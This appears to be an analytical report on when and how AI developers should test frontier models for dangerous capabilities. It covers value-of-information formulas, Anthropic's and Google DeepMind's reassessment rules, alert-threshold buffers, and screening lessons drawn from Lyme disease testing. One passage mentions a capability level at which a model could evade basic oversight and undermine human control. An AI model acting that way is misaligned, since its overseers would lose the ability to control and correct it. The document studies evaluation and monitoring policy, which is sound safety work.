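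An overrated test can be worse than no test. Suppose a developer believes its test catches 90% of models that have crossed the threshold, but it catches only 50%. For a model with a 20% chance of having crossed, the developer would expect testing to reduce its loss from 0.80 to 0.44. The actual loss would be 1.16, because the developer would release too many dangerous models after a clean result. At the true sensitivity, testing is worthwhile only when the chance of crossing is between 6.4% and 13%, so the developer should have added the safeguards without testing.

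### How larger losses move the band

The example sets L at only nine times C, but the ratio may be much higher for a danger that could kill thousands of people. The next table keeps C at 1 and uses the same imperfect test.

| L | Break-even probability | Band in which the test is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 3.6% to 41% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.34% to 6.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.7% |

As L grows, testing becomes most valuable for models that almost certainly have not crossed the threshold. Perfect information about a model that is 99% likely to be safe is worth 0.99 when L is 99, eleven times as much as when L is 9. "Near the threshold" must therefore include models that most people would describe as safe. A developer that tested only models with a substantial chance of having crossed would miss the ones where testing is most valuable.

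The upper threshold also falls. With L at 99, a developer should put strong safeguards on a model with a 10% chance of having crossed the safety threshold without waiting for this test, because even a negative result would leave a 1.4% chance, still above the new break-even point of 1%. OpenAI similarly tightened security around GPT-6 Astra before it was certain. To justify removing safeguards when the stakes are this high, a developer needs a test that misses very few dangerous models.

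### Distance and uncertainty

The probability p depends on how uncertain a developer is about a model's capability, as well as on its estimate of how far the model is from the threshold. Suppose staff could place the model's capability on a numerical scale, and that their beliefs about its true position follow a normal distribution. If the threshold is 2 standard deviations above their best estimate, the probability that the model has crossed it is 2.3%. If the standard deviation doubles and the best estimate stays the same, the threshold is only 1 standard deviation away and the probability is 15.9%.

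With C = 1 and L = 9, this raises the value of perfect information from 0.20 to 0.84. The imperfect test in the example is not worth its cost at a probability of 2.3%, but at 15.9% it has a net value of 0.43, even though the best estimate is no closer to the threshold.

A model that seems further from danger can therefore be the better one to test. One model might appear to be 10 points below a threshold, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another 20 points below it, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The first has a 2.3% chance of having crossed the threshold, and the second 15.9%. A developer that ranked them by distance alone would test the first.

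Weak elicitation, saturated benchmarks and a lack of earlier tests in a risk domain all add to the uncertainty. The bell curve is also an assumption. If capabilities sometimes jump, very high values are more likely than the curve implies, so a model that looks well below the threshold could have a noticeably higher chance of having crossed it than the curve suggests.

### The same idea in AI evaluation

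Recent research on AI evaluation uses related reasoning, mostly to reduce the number of routine tests. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that gives more trials to situations where a failure would do more damage and where earlier results suggest that one is likely. In an experiment with 70 airline customer-service scenarios and 50 trials, it found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that an ideal choice of trials could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. The advantage shrank as the number of trials grew, so targeting helps most when few trials are available. The impact scores were fixed in advance, however, so someone had already decided which failures mattered.

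*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops repeating a test once the estimated score is precise enough. In nine trial runs, it would have cut the planned attempts by 57% to 97% while changing the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The software is slower to stop when a model almost always fails, because a single rare success may reveal a dangerous ability. Pilditch suggests using the saved computing time on rare events and on tasks at the edge of what a model can do.

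A more precise estimate is not always more useful for a decision. Suppose a developer will order an in-depth assessment if a model scores above 80%. An estimate of 30–50% is imprecise but enough to decide against the assessment, while a much more precise estimate of 78–82% leaves the developer unsure whether to order one. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) proposes a stopping rule for companies choosing which AI models to use for which tasks on a fixed budget. They can stop measuring once no other choice within their budget would be better under any possibility still consistent with the evidence.

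### Losses that are hard to estimate

The biggest obstacle to using the formulas for dangerous capabilities is that nobody knows L. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to estimate expected harm. They multiply the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Anterola, Ball and colleagues describe most of their other inputs as illustrative assumptions, and they find the evidence in biology too thin to support any number.

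L also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues assume less exposure to harm when only trusted users have access, and potentially more when the developer publishes the weights. If publishing the weights tripled L from 9 to 27, the band for the imperfect test would run from 1.2% to 20%. A model with a 2% chance of having crossed the threshold would be worth testing before the developer published its weights, but not before an ordinary release.

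*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability assessments show what a model can do but do not directly measure the risk it poses. A model that has just crossed a threshold may also do less damage than one far beyond it, but the simple formulas use the same value of L for both. *The threshold model revisited* considers a similar complication in medicine, where the probability of disease and treatment outcomes may depend on each other.

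Habbema suggests trying a range of values when the losses are uncertain. If the benefit of treating a clot is between 5 and 15 times the risk, the break-even probability is between about 6% and 16%, and a doctor can still decide confidently when the probability of a clot is outside that range. This approach helps an AI developer less. If L could be anywhere from 9 to 999 times C, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and many models will fall within that range.

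The worst cases dominate the average value of L, so uncertainty about L does not justify assuming a moderate value. If there is a 90% chance that L is 9 and a 10% chance that it is 999, its expected value is 108. The break-even probability is then about 0.9%, much closer to the 0.1% for an L of 999 than to the 10% for an L of 9.

Doctors' intuitions about when to treat can differ widely from the calculation. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated break-even probability of disease for treating one common form of tuberculosis was around 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors mind causing a death through unnecessary treatment more than allowing one by withholding treatment. De Rooij and colleagues also suggest that the formula may leave out things that matter to doctors, such as pressure on hospitals, so the gap does not prove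 that the doctors were wrong.

An AI developer has another reason to set the break-even probability too high. It bears most of C, while much of L would fall on other people. If the full loss is 99 but the company counts only the 9 it would bear, it will calculate a break-even probability of 10% instead of 1%. It would then neither test nor safeguard a model with a 2% chance of having crossed the threshold, even though the test would be worthwhile for society.

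### Tests that serve more than one purpose

The formulas give the value of a test for a single decision about a single model, but test results often have several uses. *From More to Better* (2026) distinguishes evaluations that help developers find and fix a weakness from those that can block a launch, and recommends giving each one a clear role in decision-making. A biology test could help a developer decide whether to add safeguards, how tightly to protect the model's weights and which questions to filter. The developer then has to weigh the test's cost against the combined value of these uses.

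A safety framework with two thresholds also creates two decisions. OpenAI already treated Astra as High in biology, so another test for that level could not have led the company to add safeguards, though it might have supported removing some. Tests for the Critical level could still change what the company did. A developer that asked only whether a test would change the first decision would undervalue tests that could change the second.

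Results also carry over to later models. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) simulates a series of increasingly dangerous models on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. In the simulation, testers need new evidence only for levels that earlier models had not reached. With fairly weak tests at every level, they have just under a 10% chance of never noticing that a model has crossed the threshold. If test coverage drops sharply above level 6, that chance rises to 40%.

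The simulation also shows that if all the tests were concentrated above the threshold, testers would have little idea of how dangerous models were becoming until late, and might be unprepared when one crossed it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between the danger levels that models have already reached and more severe ones. Their figures are illustrative and they assume that tests never raise false alarms, but the reasoning supports testing some models that a one-off calculation would leave out.

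Old results lose value as systems change. Zhang and Esposito calculate that when sampling error is small, the best interval between evaluations is √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of an evaluation, q is how fast the system drifts and κ is how much errors matter. An evaluation that costs four times as much should happen half as often, and a system that drifts four times as fast should be evaluated twice as often. They estimated that evaluations of an AI agent that conducts job interviews stopped being informative after about five weeks. They describe that figure as imprecise, and it would not transfer directly to dangerous capabilities.

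### Results that would change nothing

A test has no value for a decision that its result cannot affect, however accurate the test is. Zhang and Esposito prove this for companies that evaluate a product but cannot repair it, or that have already set their repair schedule. Similarly, if a developer will release a model on a set date with a set list of safeguards, even an excellent uplift trial has no value for that release.

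This principle can justify skipping a test, as when Anthropic omits uplift trials that would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Outsiders need to know why the result would not matter. If no plausible result could move the probability across the break-even point, the test is a poor use of specialists' time. But if management would ignore a bad result, the test is worthless only because of how the company makes decisions, and the same test might be well worth running at a company willing to delay the release.

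The value of a test result also depends on how much the developer can do in response. Zhang and Esposito give the example of a company that has two possible faults and time to repair only one, so it gains from learning which is worse. A developer that could build strong safeguards for only one risk domain before a release would be in the same position. It could benefit from testing both domains even if it already knew it would add safeguards for one of them.

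## Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules for testing a new model again

A full assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities goes out of date as the developer trains new versions and people find better ways to use the old one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written rules for when to repeat the assessment. Anthropic's 2024–2025 rule relied on numbers fixed in advance. In 2026 the company replaced them with a judgment about whether a model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. Google DeepMind makes a similar judgment and combines it with warning levels set below its capability thresholds.

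### Anthropic's fourfold and six-month triggers

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy divided its testing into two stages. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two changes was enough:

- The model was at least four times ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains.
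- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning (extra training) and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Otherwise, Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary.

Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed, which might not be its latest release. This stopped small steps from adding up unnoticed. Suppose Anthropic fully assessed one model and then released four more, each 1.5 times ahead of the one before. None would be fourfold ahead of its predecessor, but the fourth would be about 5.1 times ahead of the last fully assessed model and would trigger a new assessment.

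In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to catastrophe, test for the skills they required, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring those skills out. It also informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round. It aimed to finish within about a month of the trigger. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

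The first version of the policy, from 2023, set the time limit at three months. Anthropic doubled it to six months after finding that the shorter interval made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and improving their methods.

### What effective compute measures

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from training the older model with K times as much computation. Suppose the older model scored 40% on a set of science questions and, judging by past trends, would have scored 52% with four times the computation. A new model that scored 52% would represent a fourfold increase in effective compute, even if Anthropic had only doubled the computation and got the rest of the gain from better algorithms.

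If effective compute grows g-fold each year, a fourfold rise takes 12 × ln 4 / ln g months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold rise would take about 7.6 months.

The earlier policy included an estimate of faster growth, based on data from 2018 to 2024. Computation grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, for a combined increase of about 11.8-fold. Anthropic informally multiplied this by three to account for improvements made after the main training run, which brought the total to about 35-fold.

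| Yearly growth | Time to a fourfold rise | Rise in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (illustration) | 7.6 months | 3.0-fold |
| 11.8-fold (estimate for main training) | 6.7 months | 3.4-fold |
| 35-fold (estimate including later improvements) | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

A fourfold rise in six months is 16-fold growth a year, so at any slower rate the six-month limit would come first. Anthropic applied the effective-compute measure to models as they came out of the main training run, so the closest comparison is 11.8-fold growth a year. At that rate, the six-month limit would usually have triggered the new assessment. Anthropic used calendar time for improvements made after the main training run because it had no good way to measure them.

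A measure of general progress can miss a jump in one domain. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science. Suppose coding had three-quarters of the weight and biology one-quarter, and the company averaged the gains on a logarithmic scale. A model twofold ahead in coding and eightfold ahead in biology would be only 2.8-fold ahead overall. It would not reach the fourfold gain required for a new assessment, although its gain in biology was twice that level.

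Anthropic's results from 2026 show that two models can score about the same on a general measure and still differ in a dangerous capability. On the company's index of overall capability, which combines dozens of benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts it substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. In one test, Opus 5 produced 99 complete attacks and Mythos 5 produced 132.

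Effective compute also doesn't measure changes made outside training, such as connecting an existing model to new software tools or offering it to many more people, which could raise the danger. And each fourfold rise doesn't necessarily add the same amount of danger. A model that can do nine of the ten steps in an attack may be of little use to a novice, but a successor that can do all ten may be very useful.

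### Distance from the threshold and weak elicitation

When Anthropic introduced the fourfold and six-month rule in October 2024, it acknowledged that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. But it still considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. After a critic questioned this online, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team clarified the claim, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation but the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. The critic agreed that the risk of crossing the thresholds had been low.

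The argument works if the distance to the threshold is larger than any gain the testers could plausibly have missed. Suppose a score of 80 on a test would indicate that a model had crossed the threshold, and better elicitation might add 20 points. A model that scores 30 is safely below the threshold, even if its score understates its ability by the full 20 points. If it scored 65, the same 20 points would take it past the threshold.

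Testers measure a model's distance from the threshold with the same weak methods, so they need separate evidence about how much they might be missing. For example, they could occasionally make a full effort on one model and compare the results. They also need to work harder at elicitation as models approach the threshold. To the critic, the timing rule's six months seemed fine for the time being, but relying on tests that old would be uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster.

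### Risk Reports replace the numbers

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped both numerical triggers. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. According to Anthropic, each report covers all its publicly available models and explains how their capabilities relate to the ways they could cause a catastrophe and to the safeguards. It also covers some internal models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

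Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research.

The old triggers led to a comprehensive assessment with defined parts. The new ones lead to a published analysis, and Anthropic decides which tests that analysis needs and what counts as significant. Under the old rule, a model fivefold ahead in effective compute had to undergo the full assessment, but the new policy contains no comparable number.

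Anthropic has kept part of the calendar rule. A model that has not changed still appears in a new Risk Report within six months, by which time users may have found better ways to draw out its abilities. However, the report can rely on old test results. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the risks but does not say how often it will repeat red-teaming or human trials.

Outsiders can now read the reasoning behind a decision to go ahead, whereas before they had a rule for when testing would happen. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organization GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

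### Arguing from a stronger model

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic released two models without expert red-teaming or uplift trials for chemical and biological risks. Both times, it argued that the new model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos 5, which it had already assessed. The evidence for that claim was much better for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, than for Claude Opus 5, released in July.

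| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 45% | 59% | 56% |
| Speeding up a low-level program | 285× | 449× | 431× |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 26× | 69× | 70× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.80 | 5.68 | 4.51 |
| Complex tests passed by a compiler the model wrote | 76% | 81% | 85% |
| Complete attacks on a browser component | 0 | 99 | 132 |

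Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. The company concluded that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case" for the weaker model, so it did not run a new staff survey or calculate Sonnet 5's score on its index of overall capability.

Recent models had already passed the levels Anthropic set on nearly all these research tests. But several of the tests have no maximum score and can still show which of two models is stronger, and the argument for Sonnet 5 required only that comparison.

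In biology, the argument for Sonnet 5 had an extra step. Anthropic judged the model comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated its conclusion about how useful Opus 4.8 would be for developing novel weapons. Opus 4.8 was not at the frontier either, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Each comparison adds a chance of error. If two comparisons are each 90% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 81%.

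Opus 5 was harder to rank. It answered more virology questions correctly than Mythos 5 and did as well or better at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble properly. Anthropic still judged it the weaker model for developing novel weapons, mainly because on long, open-ended projects it tended to spend hours checking its own work and sometimes ran out of time before finishing.

The main example was a simulated research project in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to another that was almost identical. Mythos 5 attempted the project once and delivered 30 ranked designs. An early version of Opus 5 attempted it twice, at different effort settings. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after the model stopped trying to distinguish between the two proteins, and the other produced nothing.

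Three attempts are very few. If both models had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of Mythos 5 succeeding once and Opus 5 failing twice would be one in eight. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale. It also cites a sequence-design task in which each model could study eight graded earlier attempts. Opus 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 on all but one measure.

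The protein project deserves some weight because a long project with no answer key resembles real weapons research more closely than a short benchmark does, and Anthropic warns that its automated tests may miss what matters in such work. But better elicitation might fix excessive checking. A user might get much more from Opus 5 by setting intermediate deadlines or telling it to deliver a first version before checking anything. Expert red-teamers could have tried this, but Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming because it considered the model weaker.

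Developers who base an argument about a new model on a stronger one also have to compare the two models' safeguards, because a weaker model with looser filters could give an attacker more help than a stronger one with tight filters. Opus 5 has nearly the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time, except that Opus 5 may search source code for flaws for any user. Anthropic allowed this to help customers write more secure software.

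### How Google decides to reassess a model

Google DeepMind's rules are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026). Its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research.

Google carries out a full critical capability assessment before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. It may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. It generally treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A new foundational run at the frontier therefore leads to a full assessment, however small the improvement.

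For later versions of a model, Google starts with a "material capability change assessment", usually after additional training. Staff look at the version's origin, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run lightweight versions of the "early warning evaluations", the tests Google uses to measure how close a model is to a threshold. They can screen models below the frontier in the same way.

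Google fully reassesses a model version if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition avoids needless work, since a large improvement at translation, for example, may have no bearing on a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. But someone has to judge which improvements matter before the full tests have run.

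In the full assessment, Google runs the early warning evaluations in greater depth and considers other evidence. It tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computing time to reflect what people are likely to build with it. For AI research, it can also check whether its own researchers are progressing faster. Google reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into using its models for AI research than Google does.

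Google's rule has no equivalent of the fourfold increase or the six-month limit. Google can test more often when progress speeds up, but the rule sets no period after which an unchanged model must be fully reassessed.

### Alert thresholds and tracked levels

An alert threshold is a warning level that Google sets below a Critical Capability Level. It should trip when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The trigger can include test scores, expert judgment and other evidence.

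When a model triggers an alert, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, with outside experts if needed. The plan will usually include stronger safeguards, so Google can start work on them while the model is still below the level that requires them.

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. When it made the change, Google updated its announcement *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which describes the levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

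| Level | What it indicates | What Google does |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked Capability Level | The model could contribute to significant harm | Assesses the remaining risk and applies proportionate safeguards |
| Alert threshold | The model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment | Investigates and prepares a response plan |
| Critical Capability Level | The model could contribute to severe harm | Also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

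Google has defined two tracked levels so far. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the other if it is good enough at understanding its own situation and evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

In the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team welcomes the tracked levels because they start risk management earlier, but criticizes their definitions. The tracked and critical levels for weapons differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain how to distinguish the two. The level for stealth is also vague, and the framework does not specify which tests would show that a model had reached it.

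The tracked level for weapons may give Google extra notice before a model reaches the critical level. But Google defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, so it has no alert for a model that is about to reach a tracked level.

### How large the buffer has to be

The gap between an alert threshold and the capability threshold is the safety buffer. It has to cover the progress that models can make between two tests, plus any error in the measurement:

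Buffer = growth per quarter × quarters between tests + measurement error

Suppose scores on a dangerous-capability test rise by 10 points a quarter, the developer tests every two quarters, and a result can be up to 5 points too low. The buffer should then be 10 × 2 + 5 = 25 points. If a score of 100 corresponds to the capability threshold, the alert threshold should be 75.

A model that scores 74 would not trigger the alert. Its true ability might be 79. If so, two quarters of progress would bring its successor to 99, just below the threshold, by the next test.

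If growth doubles to 20 points a quarter, the buffer has to be 20 × 2 + 5 = 45 points, and the alert threshold should move down to 55. If the developer leaves the alert threshold at 75, a model with a true ability of 79 could have a successor that crosses the safety threshold of 100 after little more than one quarter. Nobody would find out until the next scheduled test, almost a quarter later.

The developer could also keep the 25-point buffer and test every quarter, since 20 × 1 + 5 is again 25. Google may adjust its alert thresholds or test more often if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate.

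These figures leave no time to build safeguards. If that takes another quarter, the buffer has to be 35 points at the original rate of growth and 65 at the doubled rate. Poor elicitation adds to the measurement error. If better prompts could raise a score by 15 points instead of 5, the original 25-point buffer would have to grow to 35.

Anthropic's 2023 policy used the same idea but multiplied instead of adding. It set a sixfold buffer in effective compute and required new tests after each fourfold increase, which left a 1.5-fold margin for errors and delays. If effective compute grew 11.8-fold a year, that margin would last about two months. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

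Test scores also rarely rise at a constant rate. They often climb slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum, so a buffer based on growth during a slow period can be too small. In its framework, Google describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels but gives no scores, growth rates or intervals between tests, so outsiders cannot work out whether the buffers are large enough.

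### Moving an alert threshold after it trips

Google can also change an alert threshold after a model has reached it. If Google finds that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, its response plan may include updating the threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate".

Raising an alert threshold after a model trips it can be sensible, because the threshold was an estimate made before anyone had studied a model at that level. Suppose the critical level is first estimated at 100 and the alert is set at 75. A model scores 78, but experts find that it still fails at essential steps that the test does not cover. They might conclude that a model would need to score about 130 to reach the critical level. Moving the alert to 105 would preserve the 25-point buffer. If the alert stayed at 75, every later model would trip it, and it would no longer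 distinguish models that needed urgent attention from those that did not.

The same provision could also weaken the protection. If the experts still think that 100 corresponds to the critical level, moving the alert to 90 shrinks the buffer to 10 points. With the same error and the same interval between tests, a 10-point buffer is enough only if scores rise by no more than 2.5 points a quarter. A company under pressure to release a model could easily describe either change as keeping the buffer appropriate.

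Alert thresholds may also rise over time, because a false alarm gives staff a reason to investigate and raise the threshold, while a dangerous model that never triggers the alert gives them no comparable reason to lower it. Google can adjust its alerts when progress speeds up, which would counter this tendency if it lowers thresholds as readily as it raises them.

Outsiders could tell whether Google had corrected an alert threshold or weakened it if Google published the old and new thresholds, the evidence of how far the model really is from the critical level, the expected rate of progress and the date of the next test. The framework does not commit Google to publishing this information. Its main disclosure commitment is that Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

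## Two-stage blood testing for Lyme disease and what a screen misses

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a light first check to decide whether a model needs a full assessment. Doctors in North America have tested for Lyme disease in much the same way since the mid-1990s, and researchers have measured how many patients the procedure misses.

Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks. It often starts with an expanding rash, fever and tiredness, and without treatment it can affect the joints, heart and nervous system. The standard blood tests check for antibodies, proteins that the immune system makes in response to the bacteria.

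The laboratory starts with an enzyme immunoassay, a test for antibodies that bind to the bacteria's proteins. It is sensitive, to catch as many infections as possible. If the result is negative, testing stops. If it is positive or borderline, the laboratory runs a western blot to rule out false positives. The blot shows which of the proteins the antibodies bind to. For the longer-lasting type of antibody, a positive result requires at least 5 of 10 particular proteins.

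In July 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a modified procedure that replaces the western blot with a second immunoassay. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, accepted it as an alternative (Mead, Petersen and Hinckley, 2019, *Updated CDC Recommendation for Serologic Diagnosis of Lyme Disease*). The modified procedure is easier to automate, and nobody has to judge by eye whether a blot shows a faint band.

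### Early infections

*The Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests for Lyme Disease in Humans* (Waddell, Greig and colleagues, 2016) combined 13 North American studies of two-stage testing. Specificity was at least 98% in every control group, but sensitivity depended heavily on how long the patient had been ill.

| Stage of disease | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early, under 30 days of symptoms | 46% | 39–54% |
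| Spreading through the body | 90% | 78–95% |
| Late, such as Lyme arthritis | 99% | 96–100% |

Early infections are hard to detect because the immune system needs several days to a few weeks to produce enough antibodies. The two-stage test is therefore least reliable early on, when treatment would help most. For a patient with the typical rash in an area where Lyme disease is common, guidelines recommend treatment without a blood test, since a negative result would probably be wrong.

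Retesting later doesn't solve the problem if the patient has taken antibiotics. Horn, Menefee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of standard and modified two-tiered testing algorithms*, retested 69 early-stage patients after two to three months. Doctors had prescribed antibiotics to all of them, and none changed from negative to positive on the standard procedure. Similarly, an AI developer could put strong safeguards on a model that its screen has cleared, and a lack of incidents afterwards would then be weak evidence that the screen was right.

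### What the second test costs

Horn and colleagues ran both stages on every blood sample, whatever the first result, to see what each stage contributed. The samples came from 107 people with early Lyme disease and 144 healthy people from the same regions. One maker's first-stage test was positive for 54 of the patients (50%) and, wrongly, for 17 of the healthy people. The second-stage western blots were negative for all 17 of those healthy people but also for 23 of the 54 patients, so the two stages together detected 31 of the 107 patients (29%).

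In a chain like this, where a case counts as positive only if both tests agree, the error rates combine as follows:

Overall sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

Overall specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

Se₂ and Sp₂ are the second test's sensitivity and specificity on samples that the first test flagged. For the Lyme patients, the combined sensitivity is 50% × 57% = 29%. It can never exceed the first test's sensitivity, because patients the first test misses don't get the second test, however good it is.

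A better second test can confirm some of the patients who test positive on the first but would be missed by western blots. With another manufacturer's kits, the first test was positive for 40 of the 107 patients. The western blots confirmed 24 of the 40, and the modified procedure's second immunoassay confirmed 38. Neither gave false positives among the healthy people. *Current Guidelines, Common Clinical Pitfalls, and Future Directions for Laboratory Diagnosis* lists two earlier comparisons in patients with a recent rash. The modified procedure raised sensitivity from 42% to 53% in one and from 38% to 58% in the other, while specificity in healthy people stayed at about 99%. It still misses nearly half of early cases or more.

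These sensitivities are uncertain. Some of the rashes may not have been Lyme disease, which would make the tests look worse than they are. Horn and colleagues also left out 72 possible patients who had no large rash and a negative first test. This could make the tests look better than they are, because any of those patients who were infected would have counted as misses.

### Two hundred models and domains

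Suppose AI developers screen 50 models in four risk domains each, giving 200 model-domain pairs. In 10 of these pairs, the model is over the capability threshold. The screen has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the in-depth assessment detects 95% of the dangerous pairs that reach it.

The screen flags 8 of the 10 dangerous pairs and 19 of the 190 others, so 27 pairs go to in-depth assessment. That assessment finds 7.6 of the 8 dangerous pairs on average. The developers therefore miss 2 dangerous pairs at the screen and an average of 0.4 at the in-depth assessment, so perfecting the assessment would help much less than improving the screen.

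The developers could also lower the cut-off, the score at which the screen flags a pair. Laboratories do the same when they send borderline Lyme samples on to the second test. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the screen's sensitivity to 95% and reduces its specificity to 70%.

| | Original cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pairs flagged | 8 | 9.5 |
| Other pairs flagged | 19 | 57 |
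| In-depth assessments needed | 27 | 66.5 |
| Dangerous pairs found | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Dangerous pairs missed | 2.4 | 1.0 |

At the original cut-off, the developers do about 3.6 in-depth assessments for each dangerous pair they find. The lower cut-off adds 39.5 assessments and finds 1.4 more dangerous pairs, or one for every 28 extra assessments. The extra assessments may well be worth doing if missing a dangerous pair could lead to many deaths.

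But the lower cut-off helps only if there are enough specialists to do the extra work. If they have time for just 27 assessments and choose them at random from the 66.5 flagged pairs, they will find 3.7 dangerous pairs, fewer than half of the 7.6 they found before. If they instead hurried through all 66.5 and the sensitivity of their assessments fell from 95% to less than 80%, they would also find fewer than 7.6. A developer with a fixed number of specialists does better to rank the flagged pairs by score and start at the top.

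The developers could also add a second screen. If each screen had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the developers sent a pair for in-depth assessment when either screen flagged it, they would need about 46 assessments and find 9.1 dangerous pairs. That is slightly better than lowering the cut-off and takes two-thirds of the work. The calculation assumes that the two screens' errors are independent.

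The Lyme tests show that two tests' misses may not be independent. The two manufacturers' first tests were positive for 54 and 40 of the 107 patients. If their misses had been independent, at least one test would have caught about 69% of the patients. But 38 patients were positive on both, so the two tests together caught only 56, or 52%. Both tests look for antibodies, so both miss patients whose bodies have not yet made them. Two biology benchmarks could also miss the same capabilities if testers ran both with the same weak prompts or on a model that refused to answer.

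### How a screen's misses stay hidden

The example assumes that the screen has a sensitivity of 80%, but developers would have to measure the real figure. If they assess only the 27 flagged pairs, they won't find the ones the screen missed, and its sensitivity will seem to be 100%. Misses would stay hidden in the same way if OpenAI ordered Deep Dives only after worrying scores.

Medical statisticians call the problem verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983, and *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) cites their work as showing that researchers must account for how a screen's result affected who got the better test. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 145 studies from 1976–1980 found that 26% had unrecognized verification bias, and a later review of 112 studies in major journals found the bias in 54%.

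Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have a normal scan, but 40 of them have a biopsy anyway, which finds cancer in 5.

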